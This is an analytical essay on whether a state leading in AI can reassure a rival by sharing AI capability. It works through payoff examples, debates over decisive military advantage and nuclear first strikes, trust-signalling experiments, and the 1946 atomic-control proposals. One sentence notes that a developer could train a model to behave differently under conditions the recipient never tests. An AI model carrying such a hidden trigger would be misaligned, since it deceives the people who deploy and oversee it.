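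A larger prize therefore lets a somewhat smaller transfer expose a dominance-seeker. The transfer must leave the leader's chance below 0.3 − 6/V, which is 0.24 when V is 100 and 0.294 when V is 1,000. This limit stays below 0.3 however large V becomes. Burning money leaves p above q, so a larger prize only strengthens a dominance-seeker's incentive to look peaceful by that method.

The larger prize also makes a rival's mistakes about p more serious. When V is 1,000, the saving of 6 hardly matters, and a dominance-seeker's choice depends almost entirely on whether p is above or below 0.3. A rival that estimated p at 0.28 would take the transfer as proof of good intentions, but if p were actually 0.32, a dominance-seeker would gain 26 by making the transfer.

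V measures only what the leader would gain from subduing others beyond what it could have in peace. Patell and Guest point out that a country with powerful AI could simply outgrow its adversaries, and might not want to lose its reputation by ruling as a tyrant. They also cite periods of the Cold War when the United States designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a nuclear war. Some governments may therefore put a modest value on dominance even when they could achieve it.

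### Security-seekers that fear coming second

So far the example has assumed that a security-seeker puts no value on the lead. But a state that would never subdue its rival may still fear that the rival would subdue it, and may want the lead as protection. In the example, any leader that values the lead above 60 refuses the transfer, whatever its motive. A security-seeker that valued the lead at 70 would expect 10 from the transfer and 11 from refusing, so it would refuse, as a dominance-seeker would. The rival would learn nothing from the refusal, its trust would stay at 0.5, and it would oppose both kinds of leader.

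Whether fear alone would raise the value above 60 depends partly on whether the rival gains the chance of dominance that the leader gives up. Suppose the leader would lose 100 if it were subjugated, as the rival would. If a transfer left neither side able to dominate the other, a security-seeker would have little reason to regret losing its lead. If exactly one side must end up dominant, every percentage point of that chance the leader gives up passes to the rival. The lead is then worth 100 to a leader that is sure the rival would use a decisive advantage against it.

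Whether a security-seeking leader shares also depends on how much it trusts the rival. In a race with exactly one winner, a security-seeker makes the transfer in the example only if it thinks the chance that a victorious rival would subjugate it is at most 60%. If only half of the leader's lost chance of winning passes to the rival, the lead is worth at most 50, and a security-seeker makes the transfer even to a rival it believes is hostile. Technology that helps the rival defend itself but not attack would therefore be much easier to share for a leader that fears its rival.

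*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes a race driven by this fear. The race is for superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. Katzke and Futerman observe that those who want the United States to race argue that an adversary might otherwise get there first, not that the United States should expand. They call the situation a trust dilemma, because each state would prefer mutual restraint and races only if it expects the others to race. Two states in such a race could both be security-seekers, yet neither would hand over its technology.

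A dominance-seeker also has reason to fear a rival's victory. If fear adds the same amount to what each kind of leader would pay for the lead, the dominance-seeker still values it more, by 100. Some transfer can then still separate them, but the leader has to choose its size with increasing precision:

| Value that fear adds to the lead | Total for a security-seeker | Total for a dominance-seeker | Values of p that separate them |
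|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 to 0.24 |
| 70 | 70 | 170 | 0.214 to 0.265 |
| 300 | 300 | 400 | 0.28 to 0.285 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 0.294 to 0.2945 |

When fear adds 70, a security-seeker refuses the original transfer but would make a smaller one that left it with a 0.25 chance of dominance. A dominance-seeker would not make the smaller transfer. When fear adds 300, a transfer separates the two only if it leaves the leader's chance of dominance within a range half a percentage point wide. No government could estimate its chance that closely, so in practice the two kinds of leader look the same.

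A frightened security-seeker can even look worse than a confident dominance-seeker. Suppose the security-seeker values the lead at 150 out of fear, while the dominance-seeker doesn't fear its rival and values the lead at 100. If a transfer would leave either with a 0.25 chance at the lead, the security-seeker expects 33.5 from sharing its technology and 35 from refusing. The dominance-seeker expects 21 from sharing and 20 from refusing, so only the dominance-seeker shares.

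### What officials and developers say about the lead

American officials say openly that they value the lead. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported during the Beijing summit in May that Treasury Secretary Bessent thought it "of utmost importance" to stay ahead of China. Bessent added that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails only because the United States was ahead, which gives Washington another peaceful reason to keep its lead. In June he said that the "biggest risk" for the United States on AI was China getting ahead (South China Morning Post, 2026, *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn*). In September President Trump argued against slowing down because "whoever wins AI wins" (Reuters, quoted in Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). If he meant that the race has one winner, he was describing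 the conditions in which even a security-seeker is most likely to refuse a transfer.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, explained the fear at more length in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He called on developers to improve their models more slowly, and argued that a coordinated slowdown need not end the United States' lead. In a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He warned that developers associated with the Chinese Communist Party would be able to "militarily dominate democracies", for instance with AI-driven drones. He concluded that democracies could slow down only by as much as they were ahead.

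That limit is some evidence of a defensive motive. Amodei was willing to use up the lead for the sake of safety but not to fall behind, as one would expect of somebody who mainly feared the other side's victory. In a follow-up essay in November, he wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" (quoted in Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland disagrees with him and wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. Even so, if China refused a deal and was determined to race, Lifland would have the United States resume, as slowly as it could without losing.

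Some of Amodei's other statements are harder to read as purely defensive. In 2024 he called for democracies to achieve "robust military superiority" through AI, which Katzke and Futerman think gives China and Russia clear reason to worry. In a January 2026 essay he wrote that democracies needed to stay ahead of authoritarian nations and "not be subjugated by them", according to Tangermann's *Anthropic CEO Warns That the AI Tech He's Creating Could Ravage Human Civilization*. The same essay urged democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", as The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports. A government targeted in this way would find it hard to tell protection from domination. After the September essay, the state-run *Global Times* accused its author of trying to preserve Washington's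 "monopolistic hegemony" in technology, a phrase Alberto quotes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

Amodei does not govern the United States, and his company has a commercial interest in the policies he recommends because it competes with Chinese developers. His views still matter to Beijing. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military writers responded to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system. Those writers consistently treated a private firm's abilities as an extension of American state power.

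These statements show that influential Americans value the lead highly, but they are poor evidence of why. A security-seeker and a dominance-seeker would both cite fear of China, the first because it felt that fear and the second because fear sounds better than ambition. If the speakers mean what they say, either kind of American leader would probably refuse the transfer in the example, and China could not tell from the refusal which kind it faced.

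### The dispute over whether AI could make one state dominant

All this assumes that a state can win a decisive advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for that in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He argued that if AI begins to improve itself rapidly, a lead of "mere months could be decisive", because one state would have systems far beyond human ability while the other's were still roughly at the human level. He expected the resulting military advantage to hold "even against nuclear deterrents". *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, similarly claims that a state with a "strategic monopoly" through AI could reshape world affairs on its own terms. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects these passages from both works. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese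 AI?* puts China about six or seven months behind the US, so on Aschenbrenner's view even the present gap could be enough if the rapid phase began now.

Katzke and Futerman argue that such an advantage would be possible only if military capability leapt forward suddenly. If it improved gradually, other states could keep pace with their own AI projects or see the danger early enough to interfere. AI would also have to defeat existing deterrents, above all the threat of nuclear retaliation.

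The second condition is very demanding because the attacker has to be almost certain of success. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the standard calculation for a nuclear first strike. Let π be the probability that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, V the gain if it does, and D the damage from retaliation if it does not. Leaving aside a fixed cost, the strike pays only if

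πV ≥ (1 − π)D, or π ≥ D/(V + D).

If retaliation would do 10,000 units of harm and dominance is worth 100, the attacker needs about a 99% chance of success for an attack to be worthwhile. If dominance is worth 1,000, it needs about 91%. The paper then assumes, and the sceptics dispute, that retaliation would not deter a race to AI with human-level general ability, because the loser could not credibly threaten to strike back.

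Those who think AI could remove the brake describe several ways it might do so. Besides the search for hidden launchers and submarines, *Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises the possibility that autonomous weapons could knock out command systems very quickly. A paper from OpenAI describes, as an illustration, not a forecast, a case in which AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. A decade of work would then bring a century of progress at the old rate. The science would pass anything planners had expected in the lifetime of America's twelve new Columbia-class submarines before the last of them was first deployed.

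The case that AI could give a state a decisive advantage is still being made. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large lead in AI could let one state disarm another without provoking devastating retaliation. But *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, also by Pimpale, says that to gain a decisive advantage this way, a state would have to disable the arsenals of all other states at once and suffer no unacceptable damage in return. That means destroying almost every silo, mobile launcher and nuclear-armed submarine.

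In a podcast summarised by Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani doubt that a government could ever be confident enough to try disarming a nuclear rival. Nobody can rehearse a first strike, or a cyber-attack on an enemy's nuclear command, against the actual target. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, out of reach of strikes guided by AI. Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider cyber-attack the most plausible route, because the networks that connect leaders to their weapons are more exposed than the bunkers. But they think that even a 95% effective first strike would leave the stakes unchanged, because an enemy with 400 warheads would still have 20.

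Every part of an attack also has to succeed. If a state has a 95% chance of eliminating each of three forces (submarines, mobile launchers and silos), and the outcomes are independent, its chance of eliminating all three is only 86%. To reach 99% overall, it needs about 99.7% on each.

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have also raised doubts. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 paper by Jim Mitre and colleagues, alongside Winter-Levy and Lalwani, for the view that a decisive advantage requires meeting several demanding technical conditions, which together must reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level the attacker would accept. They also cite work by Coates, still forthcoming when they wrote in February 2026, which concludes that one country's sole possession of powerful AI would be unlikely to give it a decisive advantage. Of the writers Patell and Guest compare, Zachary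 Burdette and colleagues, in a second RAND paper, think preventive war by rivals least likely, while Hendrycks and his co-authors think it most likely.

Bauschard objects that a power with a better AI model must still find the minerals, build the factories, train the crews and move the equipment to the battlefield before it can use new drones. A lead of a few months might end before the weapons were ready, unless AI sped up manufacturing as much as it sped up research.

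Estimates differ widely, even among people who have thought about the question at length. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney gives a better than even chance that a country would gain a decisive advantage if it alone developed superintelligence. One reader replied that he had investigated the question and put the chance below 10%. He thought few of the imagined weapons could reliably prevent retaliation, drone swarms could be countered, and it would be very hard for AI to outdo the best human hackers.

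The sceptics have the stronger argument about a nuclear first strike. The attack would have to work almost perfectly the first time, and the argument that AI could make this possible relies on inventions nobody can yet examine. Their case is weaker against another of Delaney's routes, in which the leading country's economy outgrows the rest of the world's. A country falling behind economically may never face a single act that would justify nuclear retaliation. But it could still use its arsenal to resist the most extreme demands, so a much richer leader might have enormous influence without being able to impose its will on everyone.

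### When the leader does not believe in the prize

A dominance-seeker that believed a decisive advantage was impossible would give up nothing it wanted by sharing. In the example, it would lose 4 by making the transfer and 10 by refusing, so it would share as readily as a security-seeker. The leader's belief is what matters here, whether or not it is correct.

Suppose that the chances in the example apply only if a decisive advantage is possible, and that the leader assigns probability b to that possibility. With a prize of 100, a dominance-seeker refuses the transfer only if b is above 0.6. At b = 0.5, it expects 6 from sharing and 5 from refusing, so it shares. A larger prize lowers the threshold for refusing. With a prize of 1,000, the threshold is 0.06, so a dominance-seeker that accepted the 10% estimate of Delaney's critic would keep its technology.

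If the rival also thinks a decisive advantage is impossible, it needs little reassurance. Reassurance is harder when the rival thinks such an advantage is possible but does not know whether the leader agrees. Suppose that the rival's prior trust is 0.5, that every security-seeker would make the transfer, and that half of all dominance-seekers would too because they think a decisive advantage is impossible. A transfer then raises the rival's trust to only 0.67. The rival estimates that opposing the leader would prevent an average loss of 3.3 but cause it a loss of 3, so it still opposes the leader. It would stand aside only if it thought that at least 57% of dominance-seekers believed a decisive advantage was possible.

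A rival has good reason to worry about a dominance-seeking leader that shares AI capability because it doesn't believe a decisive advantage is possible. If AI advanced and such an advantage began to look possible, that leader would want to win it, and its earlier sharing would not have shown otherwise.

Public statements about the power of AI could therefore make a later transfer more convincing. If an American government had said for years that AI would decide who dominates, and then handed China some of its best technology, it would seem to be giving up something it valued. The same statements make a refusal hard to interpret, because they give a security-seeker as much reason to refuse as they give a dominance-seeker. They can also mislead. A dominance-seeker that privately thought a decisive advantage impossible would benefit from claiming the opposite, because a gift it could easily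 spare would then look like a sacrifice. The leader's past spending to protect its lead would be better evidence of its beliefs.

The American argument over chip exports shows how much the leader's beliefs matter. Amodei compared selling Nvidia's AI chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Tangermann. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. A government that agreed with them would be making a remarkable concession if it sold China a large number of chips. But if Trump believes his own argument that China would otherwise make its own chips, he gives up very little by licensing sales, and Beijing can learn almost nothing about his aims from them.

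## How the receiving power reads a transfer

So far, we have assumed that when the rival sees a transfer that only a security-seeker would make, it concludes that the leader is a security-seeker and stands aside. A real government may be less convinced than the evidence warrants, and a leader has to allow for that before it transfers anything.

The rival can stand aside without being certain that the leading power seeks security. After the transfer in the example, opposing a dominance-seeker prevents an average loss of 10 and opposing a security-seeker prevents no loss, while opposition itself lowers the rival's payoff by 3 in either case. The rival should therefore stand aside once its trust reaches 0.7. If every security-seeker makes the transfer, a rival with prior trust of 0.5 reaches that threshold as long as no more than 43% of dominance-seekers make it too. For a rival that starts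 at 0.1, the limit is just under 5%.

### Kydd's game in the laboratory

Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's two-round game on 321 people at Purdue University, nearly all of them undergraduates, and collected 8,046 observations over 18 sessions. For each game, a computer paired two players at random. Each player learned whether they were benign or hostile and the chance that the other was benign, which was one third, one half or two thirds. In the main round, two benign players earned $1 each if both cooperated and 33 cents if both defected. A player who cooperated with a defector earned nothing, while the defector earned 67 cents if benign and $1 if hostile. Stakes in the opening round ranged from a fifth of these sums to twice these sums. Between the rounds, players saw what the other had done, guessed whether the other was benign or hostile for a prize of 50 cents, and stated how confident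 they were.

The signals worked in the direction Kydd predicted. Hostile players stopped cooperating at lower opening stakes than benign players did. Benign players made fewer than 60% of the friendly opening moves at the smallest stakes and nearly 85% at the largest. Players' trust rose more after a friendly move at high stakes than at low stakes. Pairs of benign players cooperated most often in the main round when the opening stakes were moderate.

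However, the effects were much weaker than the theory predicts. Across all levels of trust, benign pairs cooperated in the main round just over 40% of the time at the best opening stakes. When each player had a two-thirds chance of being benign, every benign pair should have cooperated, but at most 54% did.

Low prior trust also reduced cooperation more than Kydd's conclusion allows. When the chance of being benign was one third, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80% of the time at opening stakes between 0.4 and 1. At that level of trust, an opening step separates the two kinds if it is between 0.67 and 2 times the main stakes, so every benign pair should have cooperated at 0.8 and at 1. Yoder and Haynes do not think this refutes Kydd's logic, because his model shows the workable range shrinking as trust falls. But the result is hard to reconcile with his claim that benign states can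 always find a way to cooperate, however mistrustful they are at first.

Much of the shortfall seems to come from needless pessimism. Benign players defected in 43.4% of the openings where cooperating would have been the better choice, given how other players actually behaved. With high trust and opening stakes of 0.6, for example, players who cooperated at the start earned 91 cents on average, while those who defected earned 65 cents. The benign players who defected in such cases also learned less. When the other player cooperated, their trust rose by 0.19, compared with 0.25 among those who had cooperated themselves. They guessed the other player's kind correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who had cooperated. Practice did not help, since people behaved much the same at the end of a session as at the beginning.

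Students playing for a dollar may not behave as governments do, and Yoder and Haynes accept that officials might act more as the theory predicts. But the students had an easier task than any official would, because they knew the exact odds and payoffs and nobody could dispute what counted as cooperation. A rival judging an AI transfer would have to estimate all of this.

In the example, even a perfect signal can fail if the rival responds too weakly. Suppose only a security-seeker would make the transfer, but the rival's trust rises only halfway from its starting level to certainty. A rival that starts at 0.5 reaches 0.75 and stands aside, while one that starts at 0.3 reaches 0.65 and opposes the leader. If the rival opposes it, the leader loses 10 in addition to the 4 it lost from the transfer. A security-seeker will therefore make the transfer only if it thinks the chance that the rival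 will still oppose it is 60% or less. Distrust can thus discourage a security-seeker from sending an honest signal, as well as cause the signal to fail. In the laboratory, too, benign players made fewer friendly opening moves when prior trust was lower.

### Concessions that divide their audience

A rival government is also made up of people who start with different views. In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) ran survey experiments with Americans about the 2015 deal in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Costly signals polarised opinion, because the people most likely to change their minds were those who needed reassurance least. In a model like Kydd's, by contrast, a credible signal makes everyone more trusting and brings sceptics closer to the rest.

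Suppose that two officials in the rival's government trust the leading power at levels of 0.6 and 0.3, and both favour opposing it. A transfer raises the first official's trust to 0.9 but leaves the second's unchanged. Now only the second favours opposition, so the rival's response depends on which of them decides. Average trust has risen from 0.45 to 0.6, but a leading power that knows only this average cannot tell whether the transfer will work.

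People may also give more weight to unfriendly acts than to friendly ones. In *Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment on Americans, respondents saw a foreign country as aggressive if it mobilised a small part of its army, but did not see it as conciliatory if it withdrew even a large part. If officials think this way, a leading power that shared a model and tightened its chip controls in the same month might end up less trusted than before.

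Discussion among advisers may not correct such errors. Kertzer describes a large experiment in which groups initially judged an adversary more resolved than individuals did, and then changed their views less in response to new information. That experiment concerned an adversary's willingness to fight, not its aims. The other two studies used American respondents, and Chinese officials might react differently. Still, all three, like the laboratory game, suggest that receivers give a peaceful gesture less credit than it deserves.

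### Gifts with another purpose

A rival can also have good reasons to discount a transfer. For example, the leader may have wanted something other than reassurance. Yoder argues that most models treat a state as friendly or hostile on every issue, when two states may agree on one issue and clash on another. Kydd imagines states that build trust by cooperating on trade and then cooperate on security. But a state's conduct on trade may reflect only what it wants from trade.

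Yoder compares the receiver's problem to an equation with two unknowns. The receiver does not know what the sender wants on the issue that matters to the receiver, or how much the sender cares about that issue compared with others. China might be pressing its claims in the South China Sea to gain natural resources, regional military power or control of shipping, or for reasons of national identity. The United States has much more reason to worry about military power and shipping than about resources or identity, but the same ships and bases would serve all four aims.

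States with hostile aims exploit this ambiguity by blaming their unfriendly acts on issues that the receiver cares little about, as Nazi Germany did in the 1930s when it presented its expansion as the reunification of ethnic Germans. The ambiguity can also make a compatible state look hostile. In the late nineteenth century, the United States quarrelled with Britain over several issues in the Western Hemisphere that mattered far more to Washington than to London. Once these were settled in America's favour, the two countries turned out to agree on most of the broader issues.

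A leader might transfer AI capability to earn money, to make the rival depend on its products, or to spread its own technical standards. In the example, a dominance-seeker's payoff is only 4 higher if it refuses, so it would make the transfer for any side benefit worth more than 4. If the rival thinks that more than 43% of dominance-seekers would gain that much, the transfer no longer raises its trust from 0.5 to 0.7, so it still opposes the leader.

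Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, has said that Beijing sees American proposals on AI as a trap. A government with that outlook would search any transfer for a hidden purpose. With AI, it would be hard to rule one out, because a developer could train a model to behave differently in circumstances that the recipient never thinks to test.

The nearest thing to a large transfer of AI capability between the United States and China goes from China to the United States. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, which anyone can download, including American developers and the American government. Unlike access over the internet, these releases can't be withdrawn once people have downloaded the weights.

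Chinese companies' open-weight releases reveal very little about Beijing's aims, because the companies are behind. A model that trails the American frontier by several months adds little to what American developers can already do, so publishing it hardly lowers China's chance of dominance. A trailing company also has a commercial reason to publish, since free weights can attract users who would otherwise choose a stronger American product. That reason applies whether Beijing seeks security or dominance. The releases would be better evidence of its aims if Chinese companies took the lead and kept publishing their best models with Beijing's consent.

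An American official might read the release of these models as a threat, because it can look like an addition to Chinese military power as well as a gift to the world. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of Chinese procurement documents from a six-month period that specified tools based on the models of DeepSeek, one of the companies that publish their models' weights. The number is small for a platform that posts about 25,000 notices a day. But Chinese military institutions also publish research on possible uses of DeepSeek's models, and some pilot projects have begun.

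### Whether a company or a state is acting

The rival has a second reason for doubt, because companies build the most advanced models in both countries. If a company shares its technology for its own reasons and its government has no say, the rival learns nothing about the government's intentions.

Patell and Guest think that rivals may not distinguish sharply between American companies and the American state. In 2025 the government awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts of up to $200 million each for military uses of AI. The companies and the government might grow closer as AI becomes more powerful, and a rival might believe that they already have.

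Their evidence for the last point is Xiao's 2025 Columbia University dissertation, which found that Chinese military writers treated AlphaGo as a sign of American state power. AlphaGo's victories were hard for China to ignore. After beating Lee Sedol in 2016, the system beat the world champion, Ke Jie, at a summit in Wuzhen, China, as Lawfare reported at the time.

*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* draws on 140 Chinese articles about military AI. In one, an author at the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group writes that the United States and other military powers have laid out research plans to "widen the gap with potential opponents", and that China urgently needs to catch up. This author, who works in the defence industry, treats American research as a plan aimed at rivals, but one article is not enough to establish what Chinese officials in general believe.

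This habit of mind could lead a rival to attribute an American company's power to the state but its generosity to the company. The rival would then blame Washington for the capability and give it no credit for sharing it. There would be some grounds for giving Washington credit, though. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to cut off its newest models, showing that it could overrule a company within hours. If a company then handed comparable technology to China, Beijing could reasonably infer that Washington had allowed it. Permission is weaker evidence of Washington's intentions than a deliberate offer, because a government may give way to lobbying or fail to notice what a transfer would do.

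A transfer can fail to reassure a rival that has several doubts about it, even if the rival could tolerate each doubt alone. Suppose the rival's prior trust is 0.5 and it thinks that 30% of dominance-seekers would make the transfer for commercial reasons. Its trust rises to 0.77, which is enough for it to stand aside. If it also sees a 30% chance that the company would have made the transfer whatever its government wanted, it must expect a transfer from about half of dominance-seeking states. Its trust then rises only to 0.66, and it opposes the leader.

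### Intentions that change

Even a rival that has read the leader correctly has learned only what the leader wants now. Patell and Guest add this problem to their game by supposing that a security-seeker may turn into a dominance-seeker before the decisive advantage arrives. Let s be the chance of that change, C the rival's loss from war and D its loss from domination. A rival that stands aside expects to lose sD, and one that fights loses C, so it stands aside only if

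s ≤ C/D.

If the rival expects to lose 10 units from war and 100 from domination, reassurance fails once the chance that the leader's aims will change exceeds 10%. If the rival expects domination to be ten times worse than that, the limit falls to 1%. The leader cannot raise these limits by revealing anything about its present aims.

Patell and Guest present this as a way their promise with a penalty could fail. But a penalty large enough to deter a dominance-seeker should also deter a security-seeker that later becomes a dominance-seeker. The result applies more naturally to signals that work by revealing the leader's aims, or to a later government that values dominance more than its predecessors and is no longer deterred by the penalty.

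The formula also assumes that war would certainly end the leader's bid for dominance and that the bid would otherwise certainly succeed. When neither is certain, fighting does less to protect the rival, so the rival can tolerate a greater chance of change. This is why the limit after a permanent transfer was 30% in the example.

These limits matter more the longer the contest lasts. If a change has a 5% chance of happening each year, the chance that it has happened passes 10% in the third year and 30% in the seventh. However, Patell and Guest point out that a rival that expects to catch up or gain some other advantage needs the leader's restraint to last only until then. A transfer can make that happen sooner.

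Patell and Guest also suspect that rivals will expect any change to be for the worse. No official has ever held the power that a decisive advantage would bring, so past behaviour is a poor guide to how one would use it. A transfer that shrinks the lead has some value that a promise lacks, because it makes officials less likely to be tempted to misuse that power.

### Can a rival know what a leader wants?

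Yoder and Haynes set out to answer offensive realists such as the political scientist Sebastian Rosato. He argues that, because of the Goldilocks problem, great powers can almost never be confident of each other's intentions. If he is right, a capability transfer can reassure a rival only by making the leader weaker.

Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd are among his opponents. Kydd replies that a hostile state gives up more by cooperating than a friendly one does, so a rational government cannot ignore every friendly gesture. Glaser argues that distrust is itself dangerous because a state that arms against a possibly friendly neighbour is sure to make relations worse. Cooperation may therefore be safer even for a government that is very unsure of its neighbour's intentions.

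The example partly supports both replies. A rival needs a trust of only 0.7 to stand aside, well short of certainty. If it still planned for the worst at a trust of 0.99, it would lose 3 by opposing the leader to avoid an expected loss of 0.1.

But the trust a rival needs depends on how much it would lose if dominated. If it would lose 1,000 instead of 100, it should oppose any leader it trusts less than 0.97. If it would lose 10,000, the threshold rises to 0.997. A rival that sees AI as a threat to its existence may therefore behave much as Rosato expects, even if Glaser and Kydd are right that it can learn something about the leader's aims. Kydd's reply also depends on the hostile state having something to lose by cooperating, which is true of only some AI transfers.

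Yoder and Haynes conclude that offensive realism fails as a theory of what rational states must do but may describe how some people think. Many of their players took sensible risks, while others assumed the worst under identical conditions, so the pessimism came from the players rather than their situation. In 2020 they cited the first Trump administration as an example, because it was highly confident that China was hostile while experts disagreed. This suggests that the same transfer could succeed with one of the rival's governments and fail with the next.

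### How the rival's threats change the evidence

What a rival can learn from a transfer also depends on what it would do if the leader refused. In the example, opposition costs the leader 10, apart from halving its chance of dominance. Suppose that the rival threatens harsher measures, which would cost the leader 16 but would be no more effective at stopping it. The cutoff, (c − k)/(q − p), rises from 60 to 120. A dominance-seeker values dominance at 100, so it is now below the cutoff and prefers the transfer:

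| Cost of opposition to the leader | Cutoff | Dominance-seeker refuses, rival opposes | Dominance-seeker makes the transfer, rival stands aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 20 | 16 |
| 14 | 100 | 16 | 16 |
| 16 | 120 | 14 | 16 |

A transfer made under pressure is poor evidence of the leading power's aims. If China stopped exporting a vital mineral and Washington released advanced chips to get it back, Beijing would learn that its pressure had worked, but little about American aims.

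A rival that understood this would not take the transfer as proof. When opposition reduces the leader's payoff by 16, in one equilibrium a dominance-seeker makes the transfer three times in seven. The transfer raises the rival's trust from 0.5 to 0.7, the level at which opposing and standing aside are equally good for the rival, and it opposes about one transfer in 13. A larger transfer could still distinguish a dominance-seeker from other leaders, but only if it left the leader with a chance of dominance below 0.18. Once opposition reduces the leader's payoff by 34 or more, no transfer that directly reduces that payoff by 4 can distinguish them, even if it also removes the leader's whole chance of dominance.

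In *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity*, Haynes and Yoder (2024) found the same conflict in a more general model. Diplomats often assume that a state should answer cooperation with cooperation and hostility with hostility, both to encourage good behaviour and to find out whom it can trust. In the model, a receiver that follows this rule strictly gives hostile states a strong reason to cooperate, so their cooperation is weaker evidence of their intentions. A receiver that responds less strictly gets better evidence but loses the short-term benefits of cooperating with hostile states. Haynes and Yoder illustrate the choice with British foreign policy before the First World War and apply it to relations between the United States and China.

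A rival in AI must decide how hard to press the leader for a transfer. If it can obtain a transfer large enough to keep it safe whatever the leader's aims, it has little need to know those aims, and threats may serve it well. If it can obtain only a modest transfer, threats may gain it some new technology but leave it still unable to judge what the leader wants.

Here too, the rival could make the transfer somewhat informative again by hedging. Suppose it imposes 3 of the 16 whatever the leader does. A dominance-seeker then expects 13 from the transfer and 14 from refusing, so it refuses. A security-seeker still prefers the transfer, because it loses 7 by transferring and 16 by refusing. Any unconditional penalty between 2 and 12 would lead the two to choose differently.

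But the leader has to believe that sharing will stop the rest of the opposition. Yoder cites Thomas Schelling's observation that a threat to shoot is useless unless the other side believes that obeying will prevent the shot. A leader that expected the full 16 whether or not it shared would keep its technology regardless of its intentions, so the rival would learn nothing about those intentions from the refusal.

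## Two American offers to share a decisive technology

The United States has twice offered to share a potentially decisive technology with the Soviet Union. In 1946 it proposed putting the atomic bomb under international control, and in the 1980s President Reagan promised to share a defence against nuclear missiles. Neither offer led to a transfer, but the records show what Washington would have given up and at what stage, and how Moscow understood the terms.

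### What the United States would have given up in 1946

Five weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, US Secretary of War Henry Stimson urged President Truman to make Moscow a direct offer. His *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945) proposed that the United States stop making and improving atomic bombs if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. The United States would impound its existing bombs at home if all three governments agreed that none would use one without the others' consent. The three might later share the civilian benefits of atomic energy.

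In July, Stimson had doubted that the United States could safely share its discovery until the Soviet Union gave its citizens more liberty. By September he thought that demanding reform would only cause resentment. He expected the Soviet Union to have its own bomb in four to 20 years, and accepted that his offer might shorten that time slightly. He thought it more dangerous to negotiate with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip", because this would increase Soviet distrust and make Moscow try even harder to build one. He also wanted the United States to make the offer itself, not through a conference of nations, and to make it before threats had damaged the talks.

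Stimson believed that "the only way you can make a man trustworthy is to trust him", so he hoped to change Soviet conduct as well as Soviet beliefs about America. His offer was a weak signal of American intentions. The United States would have impounded its bombs on its own soil and kept the plants and knowledge to make more, while the Soviet Union stopped work before it had built one. These terms would have suited a state seeking dominance well, since it could release the bombs whenever it liked.

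Truman and his Secretary of State, James Byrnes, preferred science adviser Vannevar Bush's plan for negotiations at the United Nations, according to a history published by the US Energy Department's OSTI. Byrnes asked what the country would do "with our bombs in the meantime". A 1945 memorandum in the State Department's files suggested storing bomb material in a form that would take time to turn into weapons, as "partial proof of our good will". The only drawback it noted was that the United States would need time to prepare the material before making bombs from it. A country seeking dominance could easily accept that delay if its monopoly might last for years.

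The most detailed American plan came in March 1946 from a board of consultants that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and run every plant capable of making bomb material.

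The United States would have shared its knowledge in stages. During the UN talks, it would explain enough theory for other governments to judge the plan. Once they had set up the Authority, it would hand over most of the remaining science. Industrial know-how would follow when the Authority was ready to run plants, and the design of the bomb would come last. The Authority would take over physical assets in a similar order, from raw materials to factories to explosives. The plan did not oblige the United States to stop making bombs at the outset. Barnard and colleagues assured their government that the United States would still be in a favourable position if the scheme collapsed at any point during the transition.

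Moscow could have learned little about American aims from the first disclosure, because the United States would have given up little by making it. The committee that sent the report to Byrnes estimated that the information might save a well-equipped country up to a year on a five-year bomb programme, and doubted that any rival could manage a programme that fast. Much of the information was also likely to come out anyway. A committee of American scientists had already recommended releasing it for the country's own benefit, some at once and the rest eventually, even without an international agreement.

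Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present a plan at the United Nations, and Baruch made the terms harder for Moscow to accept. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), presented on 14 June 1946, offered that the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and hand over its full know-how, but only once a system of control was working and punishments for violators were in place. Under the plan, no country could use its Security Council veto to protect a violator. Baruch said that before giving up a winning weapon, a country "must have more than words to reassure it". He meant the United States, but the Soviet Union, which did not have the bomb, needed reassurance at least as much.

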